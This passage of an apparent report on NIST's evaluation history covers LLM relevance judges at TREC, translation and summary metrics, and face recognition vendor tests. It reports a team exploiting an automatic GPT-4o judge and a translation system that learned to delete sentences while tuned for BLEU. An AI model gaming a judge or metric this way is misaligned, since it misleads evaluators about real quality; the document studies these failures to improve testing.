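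Agreement was much weaker on single topics, with an average tau between 0.36 and 0.54. On the topics with edited nuggets, the average tau for the main score rose from 0.490 to 0.662 when people kept control of the nuggets and the model only marked the answers. This division of labour seems sensible, since deciding what a good answer must contain takes more judgement than checking whether it is there.

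### Can a language model replace the assessor?

The harder dispute was over the relevance judgements themselves. Microsoft had used language models alongside human labellers at Bing since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Microsoft's method as free software, which gives a model a query and a passage and prompts it to grade the passage's relevance from 0 to 3.

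The 2024 track tested the software live. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared its grades with those of NIST's assessors on 27 topics. For a measure based on the top 20 passages, tau between the two rankings of runs was 0.890. When the runs were ranked separately for each topic, tau averaged 0.553. They concluded that automatic judgements "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking systems. Having people correct or filter the model's grades brought no clear improvement.

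The model generally gave higher grades than the assessors. It gave its top grade to 384 passages that the assessors placed one grade lower, and the two agreed on the top grade for only 263. In at least one disagreement, the assessor was at fault. For a query about cancer rates on the east coast, an assessor gave full marks to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, and the model correctly gave it none.

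Soboroff co-wrote that paper. Two months before it appeared, he had published the case against.

He argues that judging relevance and searching are the same task, since both predict which documents a person would want. An answer key from a language model therefore treats one search system's output as the truth and measures how closely other systems match it. No system can score above the key. If a better system finds a relevant document that the model rejected, the test counts it as a mistake. A stronger model released the next year may score worse than the old one.

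His own earlier work illustrates the danger. In 2001 he and two colleagues replaced TREC's judgements with random picks from the pool. Other researchers later explained that this method gave systems higher scores for retrieving what the others retrieved. The best systems scored like the worst, since both returned documents that few others had found.

Soboroff accepts that human judgements also impose a ceiling, so the ceiling alone doesn't settle whether a model should write the key. Voorhees's result also shows that a flawed key can still rank systems correctly. Soboroff's argument is strongest where Voorhees's second condition fails. Human assessors have no connection to the systems they judge, but the model that writes the key is probably also a component of many entries, and its mistakes will favour systems that share them. Soboroff allows an exception for a model with information that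 the entrants lack, such as human judgements on the test topics.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned of this circularity, and of the simpler problem that language models are not the people search is meant to serve. Evidence followed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024), which describes a run that a Waterloo team built to exploit an automatic judge. The team pooled passages from 15 of its own preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and submitted the passages it graded highest. The run placed 5th under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

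Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every entrant did something similar. They re-ordered all the runs by the automatic grades, then scored them with the same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored with the human judgements. Among the top five, tau was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were ranked in the opposite order under the two sets of grades.

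They also point out that very bad systems in the original runs are easy to tell from good ones, which raises tau. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs changed order. This is less damaging than it looks, because the best systems have similar scores, and with 27 topics two human assessors might swap many of the same pairs. Nobody knows whether they would, because the track had no money for a second assessor on each topic and so could not repeat the comparison Voorhees had made in 1998. The simulation is better evidence because it shows a cause as well as a disagreement.

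### The 2025 results

The 2025 track made the requests harder. Each topic was now two or three sentences long and covered several related questions, and assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4 by how many of those questions it addressed. They again ran short of time and judged passages for 22 of the 105 topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

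One new task asked entrants to predict the assessors' grades. The best attempt, which used an OpenAI model, matched 34% of them. Some matches happen by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The best attempt to match the human judgements had a kappa of 0.21, which implies that chance would have produced about 16% agreement. Another entry matched 32% of the judgements but had a kappa of zero, so its agreement was no better than chance. Yet when a panel of five models graded the passages, the resulting ranking of search systems was close to the human one. Voorhees had found the same pattern among people, who often disagreed about which documents were relevant but whose judgements ranked the systems similarly.

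One score isn't enough to judge written answers, because a system can score well on support, the degree to which cited passages back up its sentences, by saying very little of use. Among the runs whose answers assessors marked by hand, the best one, from RMIT University in Melbourne, fully contained 39% of the vital nuggets on average but scored 0.36 out of 1 for support. The run with the best support score, 0.84, contained 6% of the vital nuggets, the lowest share in that group.

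A language model also marked support, and its ranking of the runs was again close to the assessors'. But it scored almost every run higher than they did, giving the best run 0.95 instead of 0.84 and RMIT's 0.50 instead of 0.36. The higher scores hardly matter in a contest, because the order of the runs stays much the same. But a government testing a model for a dangerous capability usually has no rival to compare it with and wants to know whether it reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold here were 0.5, RMIT's system would pass only if the language model did the scoring.

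NIST had trained assessors and decades of practice in checking their judgements, which is useful for calibrating an automatic judge. But much of the knowledge of language models came from outside NIST. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Microsoft and elsewhere designed the RAG track and built its automatic judges, while NIST staff coordinated the human assessment. The assessors were also generalists who chose topics that interested them, so they were better suited to questions about sport or history than to questions about growing a virus.

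## Scoring machine translation and summaries

TREC's nuggets were one way to score text that can be correct in many forms. NIST had faced the same problem on a larger scale in its tests of machine translation and automatic summaries, where every system wrote new text. Of all NIST's work before 2023, these tests come closest to testing a generative model.

NIST dates its open machine translation series, OpenMT, from 2000 to 2015. In its early years the series was part of TIDES, a DARPA language program, and mostly tested the translation of Arabic and Chinese news into English. It followed the same shared-task cycle as the speech tests. Human judges rated each translated sentence on two scales from 1 to 5. They first scored *fluency*, how good the English was, without any other text for comparison. Then they saw a human translation, but not the Arabic or Chinese original, and scored *adequacy*,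 how much of the human translation's meaning the machine had conveyed.

A round of human ratings could take weeks or months, but developers who changed their systems every day needed a score they could compute in minutes.

### BLEU

In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed measuring how closely a machine translation matches one or more human translations of the same text. IBM presented the method at a DARPA meeting in July 2001, and DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring program from it. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, reports that the program became the main measure for TIDES translation research.

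Suppose the human reference translation is "the minister will visit the northern region on Friday", and a system's output is "the minister will visit the region the Friday". BLEU starts with precision, the share of words in the output that also appear in the reference. All eight do, but the output has "the" three times and the reference only twice. BLEU *clips* the count at two, so it counts seven of the eight words as matches. Without clipping, an output of nothing but "the" would have perfect precision.

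The program then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. These sequences, including single words, are *n-grams*.

| Length of sequence | Number in the output | Matches after clipping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 7 | 4 | 4/7 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 3/6 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. The product here is 0.1, and its fourth root is about 0.56.

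Precision alone would favour a system that translated only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore applies a *brevity penalty* when the output is shorter than the reference. With *r* as the length of the reference and *c* as the length of the output,

brevity penalty = e^(1 − *r*/*c*).

In the example this is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, and the final score is 0.88 × 0.56, or about 0.50.

Another output, "on Friday the minister is going to the northern region", is a correct translation in good English, but none of its four-word sequences appears in the reference. Its four-word precision is therefore zero, which makes the geometric mean and the score zero.

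Papineni and colleagues didn't expect BLEU to work on single sentences. They added up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the precisions, and recommended references by several translators, so that unlucky wording would affect all systems about equally. Their trial compared three commercial systems and two human translators on Chinese news. BLEU's correlation with the average human rating was 0.99 for ten raters who judged only the English and 0.96 for ten native speakers of Chinese.

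Those correlations rest on five points, and much of their strength comes from the wide gap between machine and human translations. Doddington found correlations above 0.9 in nearly every comparison of machine systems, but much lower ones among professional translators, whose work differed more subtly. Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU and NIST's variant of it with 124 human evaluations and found close agreement, provided the test set was large or stayed the same. She also suggested that raters who lack context or knowledge of the subject may fall back on something like matching words, in which case they agree with the metric partly because they share its weakness.

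### The NIST score

NIST modified IBM's formula so that rarer word sequences counted for more. Each matching sequence has a weight, calculated from the reference translations:

weight = log₂(occurrences of the sequence without its last word / occurrences of the full sequence).

For a single word, the numerator is the total number of words. If "the" occurs 60 times in 1,000 words of reference text and "minister" occurs twice, a match on "the" is worth log₂(1,000 / 60), or about 4.1, and a match on "minister" is worth about 9.0. If "prime" occurs four times and "minister" follows it every time, a match on the two-word sequence "prime minister" adds log₂(4 / 4), or 0, because the second word is completely predictable from the first.

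Doddington says the weights favor rare sequences because these carry more information and because developers then can't get much credit for producing common ones. NIST also replaced the geometric mean with a sum, so an output with no long matches no longer scored zero, and it changed the brevity penalty. An output 5% too short loses about 5% of its score under BLEU and 1% under the NIST formula, while one a third too short loses 39% under BLEU and 50% under NIST's.

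How the scoring program split text into words also affected scores. NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001) lists a change that made a price such as $1,234.56 count as one word instead of six. Under the old rule, copying a price correctly could earn a system more credit than translating a name correctly.

On all four collections that Doddington tried, the new score was more stable than BLEU and matched adequacy ratings better, but it matched fluency ratings better on only one. It weights words by how hard they are to predict, which is only a rough measure of how much they matter. For example, "not" gets little weight because it is very common, but it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

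### The 2005 evaluation

In NIST's 2005 test of Arabic translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, looked into the reasons. (Mark Przybocki had co-written NIST's official results.)

One test sentence was about an Iranian official, Kharazi, who would boycott a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The system that BLEU ranked second produced a garbled translation that omitted the boycott but matched 27 single words and 20 two-word sequences in the references. The system the judges preferred produced a translation that made clear he "will not attend", but it matched only 24 single words and 19 two-word sequences. The judges gave this translation adequacy scores of 5 and 4, and gave the garbled one 3 and 2.

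Over all seven entries, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings, but it explained 87% when the entry the judges rated highest was left out. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same text, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU.

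Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU misjudged a fully automatic system, which answers the possible objection that a partly human entry is an unfair test of a metric meant for comparing machines. Three judges rated 300 sentences translated from French. BLEU greatly underestimated the quality of Systran, which was built on hand-written rules, and ranked it below a statistical system trained on 1/64 of the available data. They concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar ones, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. NIST could spot the 2005 error because it had kept paying for human ratings alongside the automatic score.

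BLEU could also mislead when comparing versions of one system. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues let a system delete whole sentences while they tuned it for BLEU. The system dropped 8% to 10% of its input with no significant fall in its BLEU score. BLEU's brevity penalty compares total lengths, so wordy translations of some sentences can offset missing ones. NIST's scoring rule made this easier because it measured length against the shortest available reference. When the researchers prevented long sentences from offsetting short ones and tuned the system again, it almost stopped deleting sentences.

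### Counting an editor's corrections

GALE, a DARPA program that ran from 2006 to 2011, aimed to translate and extract information from large volumes of foreign-language speech and text, particularly in Arabic and Mandarin. NIST ran GALE's yearly translation tests using a measure that again required a person to take part in the scoring.

The measure builds on the *translation edit rate* (TER), the word error rate from the speech tests with one more kind of edit, moving a phrase. In the *human-targeted* version (HTER), an editor first makes the fewest changes needed for the output to be fluent and have the same meaning as the reference. A program then counts the edits between the output and the corrected text. Here are the two translations from the BLEU example.

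| Measure | "the minister will visit the region the Friday" | "on Friday the minister is going to the northern region" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0 |
| TER (lower is better) | 2/9, or 22% | 4/9, or 44% |
| HTER (lower is better) | 2/9, or 22% | 0% |

The first translation needs "northern" added and its last "the" changed to "on". The second needs one move, two replacements and a deletion to match the fixed reference, but an editor would leave it unchanged because nothing is wrong with it. Of the three measures, only HTER gives the better translation the better score.

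Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) tested HTER in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, using 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems from NIST's 2004 test. On single sentences, HTER correlated at 0.63 with the average of two human judges' scores, compared with 0.39 for BLEU with four references. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.48 with each other. Asking people to correct a translation therefore gave more consistent results than asking them to grade it.

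The editors weren't perfectly consistent either. Their average edit rates ranged from 30% to 36%, and a second group of editors, who hadn't seen the systems' output, found small errors that the first group had left in. Editing took three to seven minutes per sentence. At five minutes, correcting 500 sentences from each of six systems would take 250 hours, which is feasible once a year but not after every change to a system.

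NIST's tests moved from text to conversation with another DARPA program, TRANSTAC, which developed speech translation from 2006 to 2010 for American soldiers and Marines who needed to talk with civilians. NIST tested the speech recogniser, the translator and the speech synthesiser separately, and also the system as a whole. The combined test matters because a good translator can't fix a question that the recogniser transcribed incorrectly. But a soldier who gets a strange answer can ask again, so a conversation may succeed despite errors in every part.

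### Summaries and ROUGE

NIST began testing automatic summaries in 2001 at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), and made DUC part of a broader Text Analysis Conference in 2008. *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) describes the tests of 2005 to 2007. Each system received a question and 25 to 50 news articles and wrote an answer of at most 250 words. NIST's assessors wrote four summaries for each topic, then rated all the summaries, human and machine, without labels showing which were which.

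The conference also used ROUGE, a program that compares a summary with summaries written by people. ROUGE's basic measure divides the number of matches by the length of the references, rather than by the length of the output as BLEU does, because the main worry with a summary is what it leaves out. In *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Lin and Hovy had found that matches on single words tracked human ratings surprisingly well, while BLEU was less dependable on summaries.

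An example from Lin (2004), who wrote ROUGE, shows a limit of this approach. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and two systems write "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each output matches three of the reference's four words and one of its three two-word sequences, so both get ROUGE scores of 3/4 for single words and 1/3 for pairs, although the second reverses who killed whom. Another version, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest set of matching words in the same order. It gives the first sentence 3/4 ("police", "the", "gunman") and the second 2/4 ("the", "gunman").

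By 2007 the best systems' ROUGE scores were not significantly different from those of human summaries. But assessors still rated every system significantly below the human summaries for content. Conroy and Dang traced part of the gap to summaries that broke off mid-sentence when they reached the word limit. In 2007, systems whose summaries ended this way averaged 2.46 out of 5 for content, compared with 2.79 for the others, but their ROUGE scores were not significantly lower.

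In 2007 the assessors gave their own summaries an average score of 4.87 and other people's 4.65, and they showed the same bias in the two earlier years. The bias is too small to explain the gap of about two points between people and the average system. Hoa Dang worked in NIST's Information Access Division, so ITL's evaluation staff were documenting faults in their own scoring long before they were asked to test chatbots.

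### The pyramid method

In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the *pyramid method*, a more careful way to score content. People break several human summaries into content units, which are single facts in any wording. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that include it, so it depends on the choices of several writers rather than one assessor's opinion that a nugget is "vital".

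Here is an invented pyramid from four human summaries of news about a flood.

| Content unit | Weight | In the system's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| A river flooded the town | 4 | yes |
| 200 people lost their homes | 3 | no |
| A dam upstream had failed | 2 | yes |
| Schools closed for a week | 1 | yes |
| The mayor asked the army for help | 1 | no |

The system's three units have a total weight of 4 + 2 + 1, or 7. The best possible summary with three units would have 4 + 3 + 2, or 9, so the score is 7/9, or 0.78.

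If the system had also written that ten people died, which none of the four writers mentioned, that unit would have a weight of zero. The four highest weights total 10, so the score would fall to 0.70. The penalty is the same whether the claim is false or is true but omitted by the four writers.

This method also takes human labour, since people have to find the units in every summary. ROUGE needs only the human summaries and a computer, which helps explain why it became far more common.

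### What later evaluators kept

Translation researchers have since moved away from matching words. The strongest automatic metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation, the field's main yearly contest, now use neural networks trained on human ratings. Human raters there often mark individual errors as well as judging a whole passage. The neural metrics can recognise a paraphrase, but their scores are harder to explain than a count of matching words, and developers can tune systems to them, as they did with BLEU.

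Deutsch and Roth (2020) argued in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* that ROUGE largely measures whether two texts discuss the same topics, not whether they contain the same information. They found the same problem in BERTScore, a newer metric that uses a language model to compare words in context. The idea of counting facts has lasted better, and TREC used it in 2024 with its nuggets. ITL staff also kept working on machine-written text. In 2021 NIST had a project on metrics for automatic video descriptions, and its 2024 GenAI pilot returned to summaries.

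So ITL had plenty of experience with problems that today's evaluators face, including answers with many acceptable forms, raters who disagree and developers who tune for the score. But its methods depended on a defined task and good reference texts, and they measured the quality of the output rather than how much it could help someone do harm.

The pyramid method weights each piece of information by how many people include it, which is a sensible way to decide what belongs in a news summary but a poor way to judge what is dangerous. Suppose that testers asked four virologists to write down what someone would need to know to grow a virus. A step that all four included would have a weight of 4, and a trick that only one of them knew would have a weight of 1. If the common step is in every textbook, a model that supplies it adds little danger, while the rare trick could be what a malicious beginner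 lacks.

HTER has a similar weakness. If an expert corrects one wrong temperature in a 500-word laboratory protocol, the edit rate is 0.2%, but the uncorrected protocol may be useless. The list of corrections would be more informative than the count.

BLEU scores also meant little on their own. In IBM's tests, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two. NIST did some work on a scale with a fixed meaning when it chaired a group for the US Army that tried to base a translation metric on the government's language proficiency scale. A threshold for dangerous capability needs a similar scale, with levels defined by what a person could do with the model's help.

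The 2005 translation test came close to measuring uplift by accident. People who knew no Arabic used a machine to produce the translations that the judges liked best. An uplift study would have added a second group who worked without the machine, although the result here would have been obvious.

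## Face recognition tests on secret data

Face recognition developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. In the speech, search and translation tests, by contrast, teams ran their systems on their own computers and sent NIST the output. The face recognition test is NIST's best-known independent product test, and of NIST's older AI work it looks most like what a government might want for frontier models.

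### From FERET to a permanent test

The work began in the 1990s with FERET, a government program that sponsored research on face recognition for security, intelligence and police work, and measured progress with its own evaluations. In 2000 NIST began testing commercial products and prototypes in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST says the tests are meant to help government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology.

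NIST's face testers had ties to its earlier and later work. Przybocki and Martin, who worked on the speaker recognition tests, wrote an introduction to evaluating biometric systems with Jonathon Phillips, who later directed the 2006 face test. Elham Tabassi, who went on to lead NIST's work on the AI RMF, helped write the 2002 face reports, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2011).

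The tests became stricter over time. NIST's short history *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* records that the 2002 test barred manual intervention and that the 2006 test used *sequestered data*, meaning test data that the tester never shows developers. Until 2006 NIST had used sets of one-to-one comparisons to estimate how well software could search a database. *Performance of Automated Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017) reports that in 2010, when the FBI was buying a face search system, NIST ran real searches among as many as 1.8 million people.

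Accuracy improved quickly between 2002 and 2006. Live Science's *Feds*, an article on the 2006 results, reports that the best software wrongly rejected 1% of true matches, compared with 20% in 2002. Some of the 13 groups that entered in 2006 did no better than the 2002 entrants.

In February 2017 NIST opened a one-to-one face matching test with no closing date, and in autumn 2019 it began running its database search test the same way. In August 2023 it split the program in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identifying whose face is in a picture. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other questions, such as a person's age or whether someone has blended two faces into one passport photo.

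### How a submission works

NIST set out the procedure in *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) and *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019).

1. The developer signs an agreement that lets NIST publish the results. Entry is free and open to organisations anywhere in the world.
2. It writes its software to fit NIST's interface and sends a compiled library, which NIST can run but can't easily read. One function turns a photo into a *template*, a set of numbers that encodes the face. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score.
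3. NIST validates the library. The developer has already run it on a small set of sample images, and NIST checks that its own computers produce identical output.
4. NIST times it. The 2017 rules allowed one second to process a photo and five thousandths of a second to compare two templates.
5. NIST runs the full evaluation on its own machines, using the sequestered images.
6. A script generates the results, and NIST publishes them under the developer's name, next to everyone else's.
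7. The developer waits four months before it can send another version. In 2017 the wait was three months.

Several rules make cheating harder. The software may not contact a server or read anything outside the computer's main memory. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all tests for the organisation that submitted the software and deletes that organisation's reports. The software must also be *stateless*, meaning that its output for a given input doesn't depend on what it has already processed. Otherwise it could adapt to the test images during the test.

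NIST doesn't train or adjust the software either. Customers almost always use face recognition as shipped, so NIST tests it that way.

### Measuring one false match in a million

The two error rates are the false alarms and misses of the speaker tests under other names. A *genuine* comparison uses two photos of the same person, and an *impostor* comparison uses photos of two different people. For a threshold T,

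false match rate = impostor comparisons that score T or higher / all impostor comparisons,

false non-match rate = genuine comparisons that score below T / all genuine comparisons.

Border agencies often want very few false matches, say one in a million. A tester with 100 million impostor comparisons and 50,000 genuine ones can meet that rate by sorting the impostor scores from highest to lowest and setting the threshold at the 100th. If there are no ties, 100 of the 100 million impostor comparisons count as matches, or one in a million. If 150 of the genuine comparisons score below that threshold, the false non-match rate is 150 / 50,000, or 0.3%.

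A million impostor comparisons would not have been enough to set a threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. The threshold would have depended on the single highest score, which might come from a pair of twins or a clerical error. Even if the true rate were one in a million, a million comparisons would produce no false matches about 37% of the time.

Statisticians use a *rule of three* here. If a tester sees no errors in M independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/M. Three million comparisons without a false match would show that the rate is below one in a million, but not how far below. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, the tester needs around 100 false matches, which would take 100 million comparisons at a rate of one in a million.

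That takes relatively few photos, because each can be paired with every other. About 14,150 photos of different people yield 100 million pairs. The pairs aren't independent, though, since a man with a very ordinary face would appear in more than 14,000 of them. For this reason Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, advise against reporting false match rates down to the rule-of-three limit.

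### Searching a database

In a one-to-many search, the software compares a new photo, the *probe*, with a *gallery* of stored ones. A miss, or *false negative identification*, occurs when the person in the probe is in the gallery but the search doesn't return the right entry. A *false positive identification* occurs when the person isn't in the gallery but the search returns someone else's entry.

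Large galleries make false positives much more likely. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million people would wrongly match about 12 people on average. To limit false positives to one search in 1,000, the software would need a false match rate of roughly one in 12 billion. These figures assume the software treats each comparison separately. Some developers have found ways to keep the rate of false positives per search about the same whatever the size of the gallery.

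NIST scores searches in two ways to reflect how agencies use them. A detective with one photo of a suspect can look through the 50 most similar faces, so the search only has to rank the right person near the top. A licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day can only look at strong matches, so it needs a high similarity threshold, which excludes more true matches.

### Progress from 2013 to 2018

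In November 2018 NIST published *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), which reports results for 127 algorithms from roughly 40 developers. The main collection held 26.6 million photos, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people. NIST also repeated its 2013 test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people.

| What counts as a miss | Best in 2013 | Best in 2018 |
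|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person below a threshold that allows false alarms in 1 of 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

NIST (2018) announced that the software had become 20 times better since 2014, the year it published the 2013 results. That matches the second row. At the threshold in the third row, which a licensing office needs, the best software had become about six times better. This is still a large gain, and NIST attributed it to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning for images that had replaced the older methods.

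The exact repeat is the most persuasive part of the study. In the speech tests, either the material had changed between years or the recordings had long since stopped being secret. NIST had kept its mugshots secret, so it could reuse the same test five years later with much less worry about either problem.

Results were much worse at strict thresholds in larger galleries. In a gallery of 12 million people, with false alarms in one search in 1,000, Microsoft's algorithm missed 15.8% of true matches, though it ranked the wrong person first (or failed to find the right one) in only 0.45% of searches. The lowest strict-threshold miss rate listed in the summary was 10.7%, for an algorithm named SIAT-1. The 2018 report attributes the errors to poor photos, ageing and lookalikes. Error rates also varied widely between vendors, from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50% in a single scenario.

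Some of the best software's remaining errors came from NIST's own test data, in which even passport-style photos could be mislabeled. The software failed to put the right person in its top 50 results about as often as clerks had attached the wrong name to a photo. NIST (2021) later corrected miss rates affected by unsuitable images, such as tattoos and profile views.

### The 2019 demographic study

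In December 2019 NIST published NISTIR 8280, a study by Grother and colleagues of whether error rates depended on sex, age and race. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from mugshots, visas, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded. For the rest, the study used country of birth as a rough substitute, limited to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

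False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one comparisons of the application photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Among American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. False positives were two to five times as common for women as for men, and more common for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged.

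For example, suppose a border gate uses a threshold that gives one false match per 100,000 comparisons between Eastern Europeans. If the rate for another group is 100 times as high, the same threshold gives one false match per 1,000 comparisons within that group. An impostor from the second group who borrows a compatriot's passport is then 100 times as likely to get through as an Eastern European who does the same.

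A false positive in a database search for fraud or a suspect can lead to a false accusation. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) highlights higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots.

Many earlier studies had missed differences of this kind because they compared each group's miss rate at the same false match rate, which amounts to using a different threshold for each group. Real systems use one threshold for everybody, so the differences show up as unequal false match rates. Grother and colleagues recommend reporting both error rates for each group at a fixed threshold.

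The study did not investigate the technical causes of the differences. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Some search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable differences in false positives, so the differences weren't inevitable.

The study is also good evidence of how a public test influences an industry. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers in NIST's tests had mainly been trying to lower the overall miss rate. NIST had given developers of one-to-one software data on demographic differences since 2017, but it now planned to report accuracy in a way that would push them towards equal false positive rates. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised a "Top Tier" fairness result from NIST alongside its accuracy rankings. This suggests that vendors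 will compete on fairness once NIST publishes a score for it, although one advertisement doesn't prove that the whole industry changed.

### Accuracy in 2026

The figures below come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of 19 October. On that date, NIST's table listed 451 developers, with one algorithm each.

| Photos compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median |
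|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best results have barely changed in recent years. In March 2023 the lowest rates in the first three rows were 0.21%, 0.16% and 0.32%. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reported that NIST closed the tests until 8 September 2025 to update its computers and add new data, so NIST may have changed some of the images between the two sets of results.

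Accuracy has also plateaued among the best search algorithms. By September 2019, the rate at which they failed to rank the right person first in a gallery of 12 million was approaching 0.1%. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that Idemia's algorithm was 99.88% correct in February 2023, a miss rate of 0.12%. In 2026 Idemia claimed first place with a gallery of 12 million, and more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches that compare visa and border photos. The remaining room for improvement is mostly in searches with poor photos and among weaker vendors.

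### Objections to the test

Critics have said that NIST's results on good portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues replied in 2019 that they had found demographic differences even in high-quality images, and that their border photos were lower in quality. They added that agencies such as the FBI had worked since the 1990s to make their own photos resemble good portraits. The 2018 study also included webcam pictures, news photos and faces cropped from surveillance-style video.

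The reply is convincing for passport control and mugshot searches, where the test photos are real examples of the photos being searched. It is much weaker for police who search with a blurred frame from a shop camera. The kiosk row above shows how quickly accuracy falls when nobody supervises the camera, even when people cooperate. NIST also leaves out the officer who picks a suspect from the 50 candidates, although it called human review "error prone" in its 2018 report. NIST advises agencies to test their own software on their own photos, which is sensible but expensive.

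Vendors may also tune their software to the test, since they learn something about the hidden images from every published score. If they could submit every hour, as often as speech researchers tested themselves, they would get about 2,900 tries in four months instead of one. NIST gives this risk as one reason for the waiting period. Secrecy and the wait together probably prevent most tuning to particular images.

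Tests on secret data don't stop developers from tuning their software to a type of image. NIST tells the software whether it is looking at a mugshot or a visa photo so that it can adjust its processing. This helps an agency that will use the software on mugshots, but it also makes a high rank on mugshots weak evidence of accuracy on other photos. The algorithms are also prototypes, and a customer might not be able to buy the version that NIST tested.

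The people in the images posed for a police officer, a visa clerk or a border guard, presumably without knowing that NIST would use the pictures to test commercial software. In a later report that used immigration photos and pictures of twins, NIST states that its research protections office had found the project not to be human subjects research. That finding determines which rules apply, but not whether someone who was arrested and never convicted should have a say in how the government uses their mugshot.

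Keeping the images secret protects the people in them from having their faces passed to hundreds of companies. Using volunteers would raise fewer privacy concerns, but there have been too few of them. One laboratory study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security had 525 volunteers, who yield about 137,000 pairs of different people, far too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million. NIST could pay 15,000 people to sit for photos, but it would have to call them back ten years later to test the effects of ageing. The government's files made the test possible at this scale, but using them intrudes on the privacy of the people pictured.

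### Applying the method to frontier models

A tester of frontier models could adopt much of this. NIST measures everything itself instead of accepting accuracy figures from vendors. It gets permission to publish before anyone knows the results, so a vendor can't withdraw a bad score. Its validation step confirms that the software behaves at NIST as it did at the developer's office. For a language model, the equivalent would be checking that the version tested is the one the public will get.

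The statistics used in face recognition tests also apply to tests of frontier models. By the rule of three, a tester who wants to show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts needs 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, so a few dozen refusals are weak evidence that the rate is that low.

Sequestered data are, if anything, more valuable for testing language models, because developers train them on much of the public internet. They also allow tests on material that developers can't lawfully hold. NIST's face tests covered images of child exploitation, which investigators need to search. NIST told developers it could not provide these images. Classified information about weapons would pose a similar problem in a test of a frontier model.

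NIST could keep its images secret because developers sent their software to NIST, which ran it without a network connection. A frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send the developer each question. Secrecy then depends on what the developer has agreed to do with the questions. Leaked questions would also be harder to replace than leaked images, since a government has millions of mugshots on file but has to write each hacking exercise specially for the test.

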